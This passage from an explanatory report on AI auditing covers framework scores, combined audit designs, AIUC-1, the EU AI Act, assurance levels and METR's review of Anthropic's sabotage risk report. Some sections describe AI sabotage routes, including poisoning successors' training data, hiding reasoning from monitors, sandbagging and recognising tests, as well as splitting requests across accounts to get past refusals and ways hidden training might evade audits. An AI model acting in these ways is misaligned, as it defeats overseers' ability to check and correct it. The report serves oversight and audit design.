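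Mökander and Floridi did not report the auditor's verdict or try to measure whether the audit changed how any AI system behaved. Their study is good evidence that a large company can carry out a governance review, and of the obstacles to doing so. It does not show whether the audit benefited patients or employees.

### What AI companies promise about audits

AstraZeneca mostly applied AI to its own business. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve of these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which was first released in December and later revised.

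The assessment used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Each company received 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, where 0% means its framework does not mention the matter and 100% means it covers the matter in an exemplary way. A firm commitment ("we will") scored higher than a discretionary one ("we may"). One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

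Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The two governance criteria that concern audits make up 5% of the overall score, so a company's rank depends little on them.

| Company | Internal audit | External audit | Governance overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 25% | 90% | 38% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | 35% |
| Amazon | 0% | 50% | 21% |
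| Cohere | 0% | 25% | 7% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| xAI | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| Naver | 0% | 10% | 18% |
| Meta | 0% | 10% | 15% |
| Magic | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 0% | 23% |

Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest because its framework is subject to the company's independent internal audit, though it does not make clear whether the auditors would assess the AI risks or only check that staff followed procedure. The median score on external audit was 10%. G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, scored highest, with a commitment to annual external audits of its compliance. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, a conflict of interest that the researchers disclose.

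Anthropic and OpenAI committed to different kinds of outside review. Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", which in effect made it a review of governance. OpenAI promised outside checks of its security controls and stress tests of its safeguards, but no audit of whether it follows its own framework.

Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to develop or release a model, but most give outsiders few ways to check that they follow the procedure. None promises to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

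Companies can also change the frameworks they are audited against. In its February 2025 draft framework, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. In the August version, it stated only that it "may" give qualified outside testers fuller versions of its publications, and the framework's score fell. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the framework that the researchers had scored and published a long explanation of the changes. An auditor who checks compliance needs to know which version was in force at the time and why it changed.

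The scores measure what companies have committed to in these documents. Stelling and colleagues did not examine internal practice, so a company with careful staff and a vague framework would score badly. They argue that a public framework exists so that outsiders can hold a company to it, and on that view a vague one is itself a failing. Their assessment covers only the policy-reading stage of a governance review, without interviews or sampled records.

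### Good paperwork and bad systems

One objection to governance review is that a company can have excellent documents and still make a harmful product. Its staff may not do what the documents describe. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results.

Presentable paperwork is also becoming easier to produce, as software vendors now sell tools for preparing SOC 2 reports quickly. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, Sean Linton, who chairs a SOC 2 working group at the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), warns of signs that speed may come "at the expense of quality and objectivity". The journal's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reported that from June 2026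 AICPA staff would contact the people who review the work of SOC 2 firms and offer them extra guidance.

Defenders of governance review reply that competent reviewers check documents against practice. They sample records to find missing sign-offs and interview staff to find rules that nobody follows. At AstraZeneca, a simple question about training data showed that the company could not confirm whether one of its systems met the company's own standard, a problem that a reviewer who read only the compliance document would have missed.

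The reply is convincing when the problem is a gap between what a company writes and what it does. But a company may do exactly what it promised and still get a bad result, as pymetrics did with its hiring models. Similarly, all 59 sign-offs in a sample could be genuine but rest on a test that misses the bias. Mökander and Floridi accept this limit, writing that audits with no technical element are "fundamentally unable to produce verifiable claims" about the effects that self-learning systems may have over time.

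Reviewers can narrow the gap by starting with the past year's complaints and incidents. For each one, they can check whether any control caught it, how long the company took to respond, and what it changed. If the same fault keeps coming back, the controls are not working, even if the records are in order. This method depends on someone having noticed and reported the harm. Rejected job applicants rarely learn how the software treated everyone else, so a biased hiring model may generate no complaints. The reviewer would have to measure its outputs to find the bias.

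## Audits that examine a system and its management together

In a combined audit, what the auditor finds in the system's outputs changes how they review its governance, and vice versa. Filing a test report with a governance report isn't enough, but a reviewer who measures a model's outputs to check whether the sign-offs meant anything has started a combined audit. If a test shows that a hiring model selects women at 0.75 times the rate for men, the reviewer knows which release to trace and which tester to interview. The auditor may also learn from the files that nobody tried the model on applicants with career breaks, and can test that next.

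Several published designs specify exchanges like these, and a few schemes already in use attempt them.

### An internal audit in five stages

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes an early design for an audit that a company's own staff could carry out before releasing a system. The audit's stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The paper illustrates them with two invented clients, one that wants a tool that screens reports for child abuse and another that wants photo booths that take the picture when the customer smiles.

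During scoping, the auditors review the system's purpose and write a social impact assessment, which considers who could be harmed and how badly. They do little work on the system itself at this stage. During mapping, they find out who is building which part, interview those people, and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method in which a team lists the ways a product could fail and ranks them. For example, a photo booth might fail to respond to people who smile differently, including some autistic customers. A false alarm from the child abuse tool could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead.

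The auditors then collect documents, such as the datasheet that describes what a dataset contains and how its makers gathered it. In the images used to train the smile detector, 77.8% of the people are aged 45 or younger. Nobody has run a test yet, but an auditor who reads this figure has good reason to try the detector on older faces.

The auditors use the failure analysis to decide what to test, then update it with the results. They also rate each risk by combining its likelihood, estimated from the tests, with its severity, drawn from the impact assessment and the interviews. This rating requires both halves of the audit. If the booth missed one smile in twenty and the screening tool missed one abused child in twenty, the test results would look the same despite the difference in severity. However, the likelihood estimates are shaky because they come from adversarial tests, which are a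 poor guide to how often a system fails in ordinary use.

Raji and colleagues also warn against interpreting a measurement without considering its social setting. They call this an abstraction error, which means drawing a wrong conclusion about the whole from a sound finding about one part. A detector could find smiles equally well on every face and still mislead a client who takes a smile as proof of happiness.

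In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the aims from scoping and agree on a plan with the engineers. For the booth, they might retrain the model on more varied faces and leave the automatic trigger off unless the customer turns it on. They might cancel the child abuse tool. The paper does not specify how similar results must be across groups for a system to pass, though it suggests that the field could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering. It also acknowledges that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit.

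### Three audits that feed one another

The 2020 procedure suits a company that builds a system and can see all its parts. With large language models, one company usually trains the model and many others build products on it. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposed three audits by outsiders and specified what each should pass to the others. A blueprint for generative AI by Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar followed in 2024.

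A governance audit examines the company that provides the model. The auditors review how it manages quality and risk, map who is responsible for what, and record how the model was developed, including its intended uses. A model audit tests the model before release for characteristics likely to carry over into products. The paper suggests testing performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, resistance to leaking training data, and truthfulness. TruthfulQA, one test of truthfulness, has 817 questions in 38 subject areas, but a model that scores well on it may still be unreliable in a specialised field. An application audit examines a single product. The auditors check that the product's purpose is legal and fits the model's intended uses, and they monitor the product's effects on people and the environment.

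Suppose a company builds a hiring assistant on a language model that it licenses. The governance audit shows that the provider forbids customers to reject applicants without human involvement, and the model audit shows that the model misreads CVs written in non-standard English. The application auditor would check whether the assistant ever rejects anyone on its own and test it with such CVs. If it did badly, the auditor's logs would go to the provider, which should improve the model or at least correct its model card. At the next governance audit, the auditors would check whether the provider has a procedure for acting on such feedback, since it could otherwise file the logs and change nothing.

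The three audits require different access and skills, so different firms may carry them out. Governance auditors need access to the provider's documents, staff and premises. Model auditors need to work with the model and its training data as a developer would, but don't need to review the organisation's processes. Application auditors often need only black-box access.

Splitting the work makes the scheme feasible, but it also makes the auditors depend on one another's reports. Mökander and colleagues note that governance reports usually stay private, though auditors can prepare extracts for regulators and for companies that build on the model. An application auditor could miss a warning that the extract omits. The scheme also exempts companies that build on the model from governance audits because there are too many of them. The application auditor would check that the hiring company had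 a plan for monitoring its assistant, but nobody would review in full how its managers decide what to release.

### The Carnegie Mellon framework

Neither of these papers reports a trial on a real system. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University present a procedure for outside auditors, which they tried on two systems. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, paid for part of the research. The researchers call their procedure "assurance" and reserve "audit" for a retrospective check of outcomes, but the procedure is a combined audit with four components.

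A **responsibility matrix** is a grid whose rows are six groups of people (leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities) and whose columns are five phases of a system's life, from deciding what it is for to monitoring it in use. The auditor fills in how involved each group was in each phase and uses the grid to decide whom to question about what. If the monitoring column is empty because nobody was responsible for it, the auditor has a finding before questioning anyone.

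In one interview protocol, most interviewees describe their responsibilities in each phase and how they carried them out. They also answer questions specific to their role. Leaders explain what would make them shut the system down, deployers explain how they would know when to go back to an earlier version, and end-users explain how they turn the model's output into a decision. Members of affected communities answer a shorter set of questions about how the model could affect them and how they can give feedback.

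While interviewing, the auditor collects data, source code, models and documentation. The auditor uses a maturity matrix with 41 categories and gives each category two grades from 1 ("lagging") to 4 ("industry-leading"), one for process, based on the interviews, and one for outcomes, based on the collected material. In the category for responding to harm, a team earns the top process grade by thinking through enough possible situations, including ones in which it would turn the model off. The top outcome grade requires working alerts, clear roles and a tested rollback procedure, so a team with a thorough plan but no means of carrying it out would get a 4 for process and a 1 for outcomes.

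**A report template.** The auditor gives each phase and the whole system one of four ratings:

1. The auditor did not have enough access to judge.
2. The system falls short of baseline expectations in the industry.
3. It meets the baseline but not best practice.
4. It meets best practice.

For every category graded 1 or 2, the auditor also recommends steps towards the next grade up, using the wording of the matrix.

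The outcomes column differs somewhat from output testing because many of its rows grade the results of management work, such as a user guide or a monitoring system, rather than the model's answers. The auditor also fills it in from material the organisation provides, which may include the organisation's own test results. If the auditor doubts those results, running new tests makes sense, but the template includes no instruction to do so.

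The rules for the overall rating are strict. If the auditor cannot grade even one item, the system gets a 1. Otherwise, if *m* is the lowest of the 82 grades, the rating is

min(*m* + 1, 4)

A single "lagging" grade therefore limits the whole system to a 2, whether the grade is for poor paperwork or for having no way to stop a harmful model. Suppose a well-run organisation had only a 1% chance of a lagging grade on each item, independently of the others. Its chance of getting no lagging grades across all 82 items would be 0.99⁸², or about 44%.

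The rating also hides disagreements between the process and outcome grades, which a combined audit is good at finding. A system with excellent processes and poor outcomes can get the same rating as one with the reverse, although the first probably needs better tests and the second may have been lucky. The report lists both grades for every category, and they are a better place to start than the rating.

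### Two trials and six experts

The first trial examined a retired tool for tagging business documents at a private firm with more than 1,000 employees. The researchers interviewed four employees and learned that leaders had pushed the project to show that the business was "doing something in the AI domain", despite little evidence that it was technically feasible. The team had also not adequately consulted the intended users, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The tool was poorly received in testing and was never deployed.

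The second system, which was still in testing, was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed seven people there, including three end-users. Three successive teams had worked on the system, which left gaps in what current staff knew about it. One end-user wanted concrete information about the model's effects on people but had no way to get it. The researchers did not interview anyone who needed housing, and the same end-user doubted that such people would understand the questions.

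These findings are useful, but they came from interviews. Kim and colleagues did not collect the training data, performance figures or documentation for either system. They therefore tested only the governance half of their framework, so the trials cannot show how well the two halves work together. An auditor who applied the rating rules strictly to this evidence would have to give both systems a 1, for inadequate access.

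The trials were not fully independent tests either. The researchers used interviews from the first trial to design the maturity matrix, then revised their questions before the second. They applied the framework themselves and did not compare it with any other method, so an experienced consultant might have found the same problems without it. Two successes in cases that were not randomly chosen are also weak evidence of how often the method works. Even with random selection, a method that found useful problems in only 22% of systems would succeed in both cases about 5% of the time.

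The researchers acknowledge most of this. They call their evidence exploratory, do not claim that good processes cause good outcomes, and write that a true test of effectiveness would be a randomised study over several years.

They also interviewed six experts, mostly from finance and the car industry, whom they found through professional contacts. Each expert judged the plan from a presentation of about ten minutes, without using it. Most found it comprehensive and easy to learn. One, from a non-profit organisation, liked that it covered both kinds of evidence because people usually "fight over" which to examine.

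The criticisms were more informative:

- Three experts wanted changes for companies that buy a model from someone else, such as a separate role for the people who integrate it.
- One found the framework too high-level, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI.
- Three warned that auditors' skills or judgements could vary, and one of them said that errors could be "quite severe" if the system was risky.
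- One could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, because internal teams know the business better.

Two experts also recommended an ongoing partnership between the auditor and the organisation. That might help the organisation improve, but an auditor who has spent a year advising a team will find it harder to give its work a bad grade.

Kim and colleagues conclude that if money is short, an audit may be most valuable at the very beginning, when a team is deciding whether to build anything. Their document-tagging case supports this, since a few conversations with users might have saved the project's cost. But an audit that early can examine only governance evidence, so an organisation that can afford only one audit would have to forgo testing the system's outputs.

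### Where tests and records should agree

The table below applies the process and outcome pairs in the Carnegie Mellon matrix to a company that sells hiring software. The tests and mismatches are examples that an auditor would adapt to the system.

| Stage | Question | Output test | Governance record | Mismatch to look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Is the tool worth building? | Compare a prototype's shortlists with recruiters' own | Business case; notes from meetings with recruiters | The business case promises better shortlists, but the prototype's are no better |
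| Design | Does the training data suit the applicants? | Compare error rates for groups that are rare in the data | Datasheet | The datasheet describes the data as representative, but errors cluster in one group |
| Design | Did the team choose a sensible measure of fairness? | Recalculate the results with another measure | Dated minutes explaining the choice | The team chose the only measure on which the model passes, after seeing the results |
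| Design | Was the model ready for release? | Repeat the bias test on the released version | Test report and sign-off | The approved version fails the repeated test |
| Deployment | Are customers using the version that was audited? | Send the same applications to both versions | Change log and server log | The outputs differ, but the log shows no change |
| Deployment | Do recruiters use the scores as intended? | Compare the scores with recruiters' decisions | User guide and training records | The guide calls for judgement, but recruiters accept almost every score |
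| Deployment | Would the company notice a problem? | Calculate impact ratios from recent decisions | Alerts, complaints and responses | The ratio has been low for months, but nobody has opened an investigation |
| Deployment | Can the company stop the tool? | Practise a rollback on a copy | Rollback plan with a named owner | The plan looks complete, but the earlier version no longer runs |

When the live system differs from the audited version, the cause is often configuration drift, meaning a change in prompts, filters, tools or settings that may not count as a new version under the company's rules.

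When test results conflict with the company's records, the auditor can't tell from the conflict alone which is wrong. If an approved model fails a repeated bias test, the original tester may have made a mistake, but the auditor may also have used a different sample of applicants or the wrong version of the model. The auditor should check the sample and the model version before blaming the company. The company's tester and the auditor can also get the same wrong result if they both use a dataset that leaves out the applicants whom the model treats badly.

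### AIUC-1 and its pairing with SOC 2

Companies can already buy a combined audit of AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as sending emails or issuing refunds. The audit follows AIUC-1, a standard created by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also insures AI agents. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that contributed to the standard, certification requires quarterly red-teaming, in which testers attack the agent, and an annual review of operational, legal and technical controls.

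A company seeking certification first decides which agents to include. A guide from the Cloud Security Alliance recommends starting with the riskiest, such as those with the most freedom to act or the most sensitive data. AIUC's staff then look for gaps in the company's policies, safeguards and testing, and help close them. The whole process typically takes four to eight weeks.

AIUC runs the technical tests, while a separate firm, chosen and paid by the company seeking certification, collects the other evidence and writes the report. According to Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that became fully accredited for this work in November, the auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before it can be certified. The auditor can use the logs to follow up on test results. For example, if a tester tricks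 the agent into issuing a refund, the auditor can look for similar refunds in the logs and check whether anyone noticed them.

AIUC also accredits the auditors. It accredited the first, the compliance firm Schellman (2026), in February. Schellman had earlier become the first certification body that ANAB, the US national accreditation board, accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, but that accreditation does not cover Schellman's work on AIUC-1.

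AIUC controls the standard, helps clients prepare, tests their agents and decides who may audit them. ISO/IEC 42006, by contrast, bars certifiers from advising their clients on such matters. AIUC has some reason to be strict, since it could lose money if an agent it insures causes harm. But it also earns money from companies that want certificates, and no outside accreditation body checks how it balances these incentives. Readers of a certificate should therefore find out who ran the tests and on which agent.

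They should also be wary of how companies describe the result. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to accounting firms, announced in May that its certification by Schellman "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely". Thousands of failed attacks are good evidence that an agent resists attacks of those kinds but, like a clean output test, they do not establish that it is safe in general.

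In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced that they would pair AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 report. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call the combination the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. Schellman, which helped develop the offering and sells it, describes it as a single examination of cyber and AI risk.

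Combining system tests with governance reviews is sensible because each provides evidence the other lacks. Red-teaming shows how an agent responds to an attack, which a SOC 2 report does not, but it doesn't show whether staff controlled changes to the agent between tests. An auditor with both kinds of evidence could use the change records to confirm that the testers attacked the same agent that customers use. The client would also avoid having to provide much of the same evidence twice.

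Part of the baseline may soon change because the AICPA is revising the criteria for SOC 2 reports, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). Comments are open until 15 January 2027. The combined examination covers particular systems and controls, while the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose are for audits of whole frontier AI companies.

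### Singapore's AI Verify

Singapore's government launched AI Verify, a testing framework with free software, in 2022. Companies can use it without hiring an auditor. It is organised around 11 principles, and the software runs technical tests for three of them: fairness, explainability and robustness. For the others, such as accountability and human oversight, the company answers a list of process checks and points to documents as evidence. Both sets of results go into one report.

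When an audit assesses fairness, its output tests and process checks can inform each other. The software can calculate several measures of fairness, but the company has to choose which one suits a hiring tool and explain that choice in the process checks. Readers need the explanation to judge whether the measure made sense, and the score to see how the model performed.

AI Verify does not set a pass mark or guarantee that a system is safe. The original software worked only with fairly conventional models, such as those that classify images or make predictions from tables of data, so the foundation that maintains it later released a separate toolkit for language models. A company that tests itself with these tools may find and fix real problems, but outsiders still have reason to want an independent check.

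### Annex VII of the EU AI Act

Annex VII of the EU's AI Act sets out how a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products, examines a high-risk AI system before it goes on the market. The notified body assesses both the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation. The quality management system covers matters such as design control, testing, data management and the reporting of serious incidents.

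The law specifies when the auditor, called a notified body, should move from reviewing documents to testing. The notified body starts with the technical documentation, which includes the provider's test results, and can get full access to the training, validation and test data if needed. If the evidence is insufficient, it may ask the provider for more evidence or further tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can also request access to the trained model and its parameters, but only when other reasonable ways of checking have failed.

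After certification, the notified body periodically audits the quality management system to check that the provider still follows it, and may run new tests on the AI system during those audits. The provider must also report planned changes that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose, and the notified body decides whether those changes require a new assessment. If a system fails an assessment because of its training data, the provider has to retrain it before applying again.

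This links output tests and governance review more strongly than AI Verify does, because an independent body can act on its doubts. However, the notified body relies heavily on the provider's documentation to decide what to examine. If a provider never thought to test its system on older people, its documentation might look orderly and still not reveal the problem.

The EU has postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 the obligations for most systems that the AI Act lists as high-risk by use, so there is little experience of how these audits work. The audits, set out in Annex VII, will apply to only some high-risk systems, mainly biometric ones such as remote facial recognition. Some providers of biometric systems can choose self-assessment instead if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. Providers of hiring software, which is also listed as high-risk, check their own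 management and models without a notified body.

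## The case for auditing the whole company

The EU's notified bodies assess one AI system at a time, together with the management behind it. A company that builds the most capable AI has many systems at once, some of which the public never sees. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser who founded the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), therefore thinks auditors should shift their focus from individual models to the companies that build them. He discusses this view on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026).

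Brundage and colleagues set out the full argument in January 2026. They count a general-purpose system as frontier AI if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. They want outsiders with deep access to confidential information to check the safety and security claims of these systems' developers and compare the developers' practices with relevant standards.

These audits would cover four kinds of risk:

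- deliberate misuse, such as a criminal using AI in a cyberattack
- unintended behaviour, such as an AI agent deleting important files
- failures of information security
- harms that emerge as people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot

The list leaves out structural risks, such as people gradually losing skills they hand over to AI. Brundage and colleagues compared the list with the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database. The only incidents it did not cover either did not involve frontier AI, such as accidents with self-driving cars, or did no very significant harm. Comparing the list with past incidents is a useful check for familiar harms but a poor guide to catastrophes that have not happened yet.

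For each risk, the lead auditor would examine models and the systems around them, computing hardware, and governance. Training a large model takes a huge number of specialised chips, so an auditor who knows how many chips a company has and how they were used can look for training runs that nobody mentioned. A company that can't account for its chips may have lost track of its own work or may be hiding something. Governance evidence helps the auditor decide how far to trust the other evidence. For instance, a safety report deserves less trust if its writers were under pressure to approve a release.

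### Four ways to get the company wrong

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors who examine only single systems risk making abstraction errors, in which they judge the whole by one part. The researchers describe four types of these errors.

An auditor may examine only the most visible or best-behaved system, but developers also keep experimental versions, custom versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. In early 2026, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic chose not to release its latest Mythos model to the public because of concerns about it. An auditor who tested only Anthropic's public products at the time could have written an accurate report that missed the company's newest model.

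Changes to a system's configuration can make a correct test result obsolete, even if the model stays the same. An auditor might test a chatbot behind a strict filter, and a month later the company might relax the filter and give the chatbot a new tool. Some providers have also switched to weaker or compressed models when their servers were overloaded, without telling the evaluators who were testing their systems.

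Safe parts can also combine into something unsafe. A model may refuse to plan a cyberattack but help with each harmless-looking step when a user spreads the requests over several accounts. Researchers have demonstrated this method, and attackers have since used it. A tester who reads one conversation at a time would find nothing wrong, so the auditor needs to know whether the company looks for patterns across accounts. An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and condemn a model for its dangerous abilities even though the controls around it keep the risk low.

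Lastly, a company may protect its product much better than its secrets. Its public service might have secure logins, limits on use and monitoring for abuse, while the model's weights sit on a poorly guarded server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of those protections. Thieves have stolen AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

These cases are convincing warnings against judging a company by one system, but not every reader needs a verdict on the company. A hospital choosing a chatbot mostly wants to know about that chatbot, and a favourable report on the company could hide one bad product among many good ones. Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit may focus on a single component, provided the auditor relates the conclusions to the company as a whole.

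### The AI Assurance Levels

A company audit could mean a few weeks of testing or permanent inspection. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. A high level does not mean the company is safe, since an auditor could be highly confident that its safeguards are poor.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Example of a conclusion |
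|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | The auditor got the same results as the company's own tests, and staff followed the release procedure for this system |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | The auditor sees all major training runs, and chip records rule out hidden runs above an agreed size |
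| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Hardware checks and cryptographic logs show that the company kept to agreed limits on training, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

The costs are loose estimates, which Brundage and colleagues describe as very uncertain.

At AAL-1, auditors query several versions of one system, read its written reasoning and can switch off its safety filters. They run private tests for dangerous abilities and do some red-teaming. They also interview a few key staff and read an organisation chart, signed statements and a limited set of internal documents. These checks should reveal dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, basic failures in safeguards, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documentation. But the auditors rely largely on what the company tells them, so they could miss an undisclosed system, a rule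 that staff ignore, or a deliberate lie.

AAL-2 auditors have gray-box access to the main systems, along with samples of training logs and records of how the company used its chips. They repeat some of the company's own tests, look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, and check that customers are using the model they tested. To review governance, they read release checklists, decision records and incident reports, and interview staff in safety, security, policy and product teams. They can find careless work and cherry-picked test results, but they assume that the areas they sample are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

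At AAL-3, auditors may examine any part of the company. They have white-box access to all its models, review major training runs and releases as they happen, and can interview all relevant staff. Software alerts them when a model's behaviour changes. Someone other than the company must fund the audit. The auditors should catch most concealment, but not by a company that has tampered with the monitoring equipment.

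Chip records can't rule out hidden training altogether, but they can limit its size. Take a company that has 100,000 chips and can account for 97% of their time over 90 days. The missing 3% is

0.03 × 100,000 × 90 = 270,000 chip-days

which is enough to run 10,000 chips for 27 days. The auditor then has to judge whether anyone could train a dangerous model with that much computing power.

AAL-4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat whenever it can, such as a rival government that wants to verify a treaty on AI. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and attack their own verification tools to find weaknesses. Employees can earn bounties for reporting undisclosed hardware. These auditors should detect even fairly small hidden training runs, but they could still miss an entirely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw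 in a trusted form of cryptography.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. This fits poorly with their main argument. An AAL-1 audit covers one system and supports few conclusions about the rest of the company, and neither level is likely to expose fraud. Auditors only really examine the whole company at AAL-3 and above.

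### METR's review of the sabotage risk report

Brundage and colleagues count an October 2025 review by Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) among the first AAL-1 audits. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), in which Anthropic staff assessed whether the company's models might sabotage human work. They concluded that the risk of a model contributing substantially to a later catastrophe in this way was "very low, but not fully negligible".

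The Anthropic report covered nine routes to disaster, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It made three general claims about Claude Opus 4, then one of the company's leading models: the model was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

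METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes about ten weeks of work. METR read the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review of it, and sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour. It also asked Anthropic to confirm or deny a checklist of assumptions, for example that the model had never been seen deliberately underperforming in a test. It then sought interviews with employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched. By publication, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies.

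METR ran no new tests for the review. It considered trying Anthropic's monitoring tools on examples of bad behaviour, but decided after talking to Anthropic's researchers that the examples did not closely match what the tools were meant to detect. It did use its earlier measurements of how long a task Claude models could complete.

The checklist led to the most useful finding. If developers penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to conceal its intentions instead of changing them. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report as a result.

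METR listed 23 issues in an earlier version of its review, six of them significant, and 12 in the final version, three of them significant. Anthropic had fixed many of the original problems, though some of the final 12 were new. The three significant issues were:

- The model might pursue a bad goal without ever spelling it out in its reasoning.
- It might recognise tests more easily than Anthropic assumed.
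- Anthropic had not explained how difficult some kinds of sabotage would be, such as poisoning training data.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, partly because the model's abilities were limited. This reason will not apply to much more capable models.

The review is good evidence that an outsider can improve a company's safety case by asking precise questions. It also fits the description of AAL-1, because METR caught what appears to have been an honest mistake but could not verify everything it was told. For example, METR had no direct way to check Anthropic's estimates of computing power. It also could not publish the checklist answers, and Anthropic reviewed the text before publication under a confidentiality agreement, but made no changes. The review is much weaker evidence for auditing whole companies, because it covered one type of risk from a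 narrow group of models and included none of the new tests that AAL-1 calls for.

### The forecasts and events up to December 2026

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that AAL-1 was already achievable. That claim has held up, since METR has repeated the exercise. In March it reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear, though some parts could use more analysis. In May METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI that automates research and development (METR, 2026).

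Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be ready by early to mid-2026 if the industry invested in standard methods and ways to protect companies' secrets. In September, Krywko reported that there was still no standard for what a rigorous audit involves, so at least one of these conditions had not been met on time. There is little public evidence that anyone has completed a full AAL-2 audit.

The forecasts that AAL-3 would be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 also assumed that enough investment would begin soon, and neither date has arrived. Some of the technology has advanced. At the start of the year, developers and evaluators had managed to keep their secrets from each other only in tests of small systems that were not in commercial use. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of this kind that AVERI ran in August on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite,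 a commercial Google model. AVERI's questions and Google's model weights were encrypted before they entered a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer. Both sides could confirm beforehand which code would run there, and only AVERI could decrypt the answers.

This was a step forward, but Flash-Lite is a small model and was well behind the frontier by then. AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence and published no safety score, so outsiders learned that the method works but not how safe the model is. Other methods are at an earlier stage. In May, more than 100 researchers and engineers met at FAR.AI's workshop to discuss techniques such as zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else.

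A less technical part of AAL-3 is also in use. Brundage and colleagues suggested placing auditors inside companies as a simple form of continuous monitoring, and Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. Some companies may therefore adopt parts of AAL-3 before anyone has standardised AAL-2.

Legislation may soon increase demand for audits. Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

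### Cost, depth and reach

One objection to these audits is their cost. Fortune (2026) reported that AVERI wanted to raise $13 million for 14 staff and two years of operations, or $6.5 million a year. A single AAL-3 audit could cost a similar amount. The biggest developers could easily afford it, but a company that paid for an audit would bear an expense that careless rivals could avoid.

Brundage and colleagues reply that the higher levels make sense only where a mistake would have very serious consequences, and that automation may lower prices. They also want governments to require audits of the AI they buy, so that responsible companies are not at a disadvantage. AVERI does not plan to sell audits widely, and Brundage told Fortune that accounting firms, testing companies or start-ups could do the work. The AI Underwriting Company, which created AIUC-1 and helps fund AVERI, could benefit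 if audits became routine.

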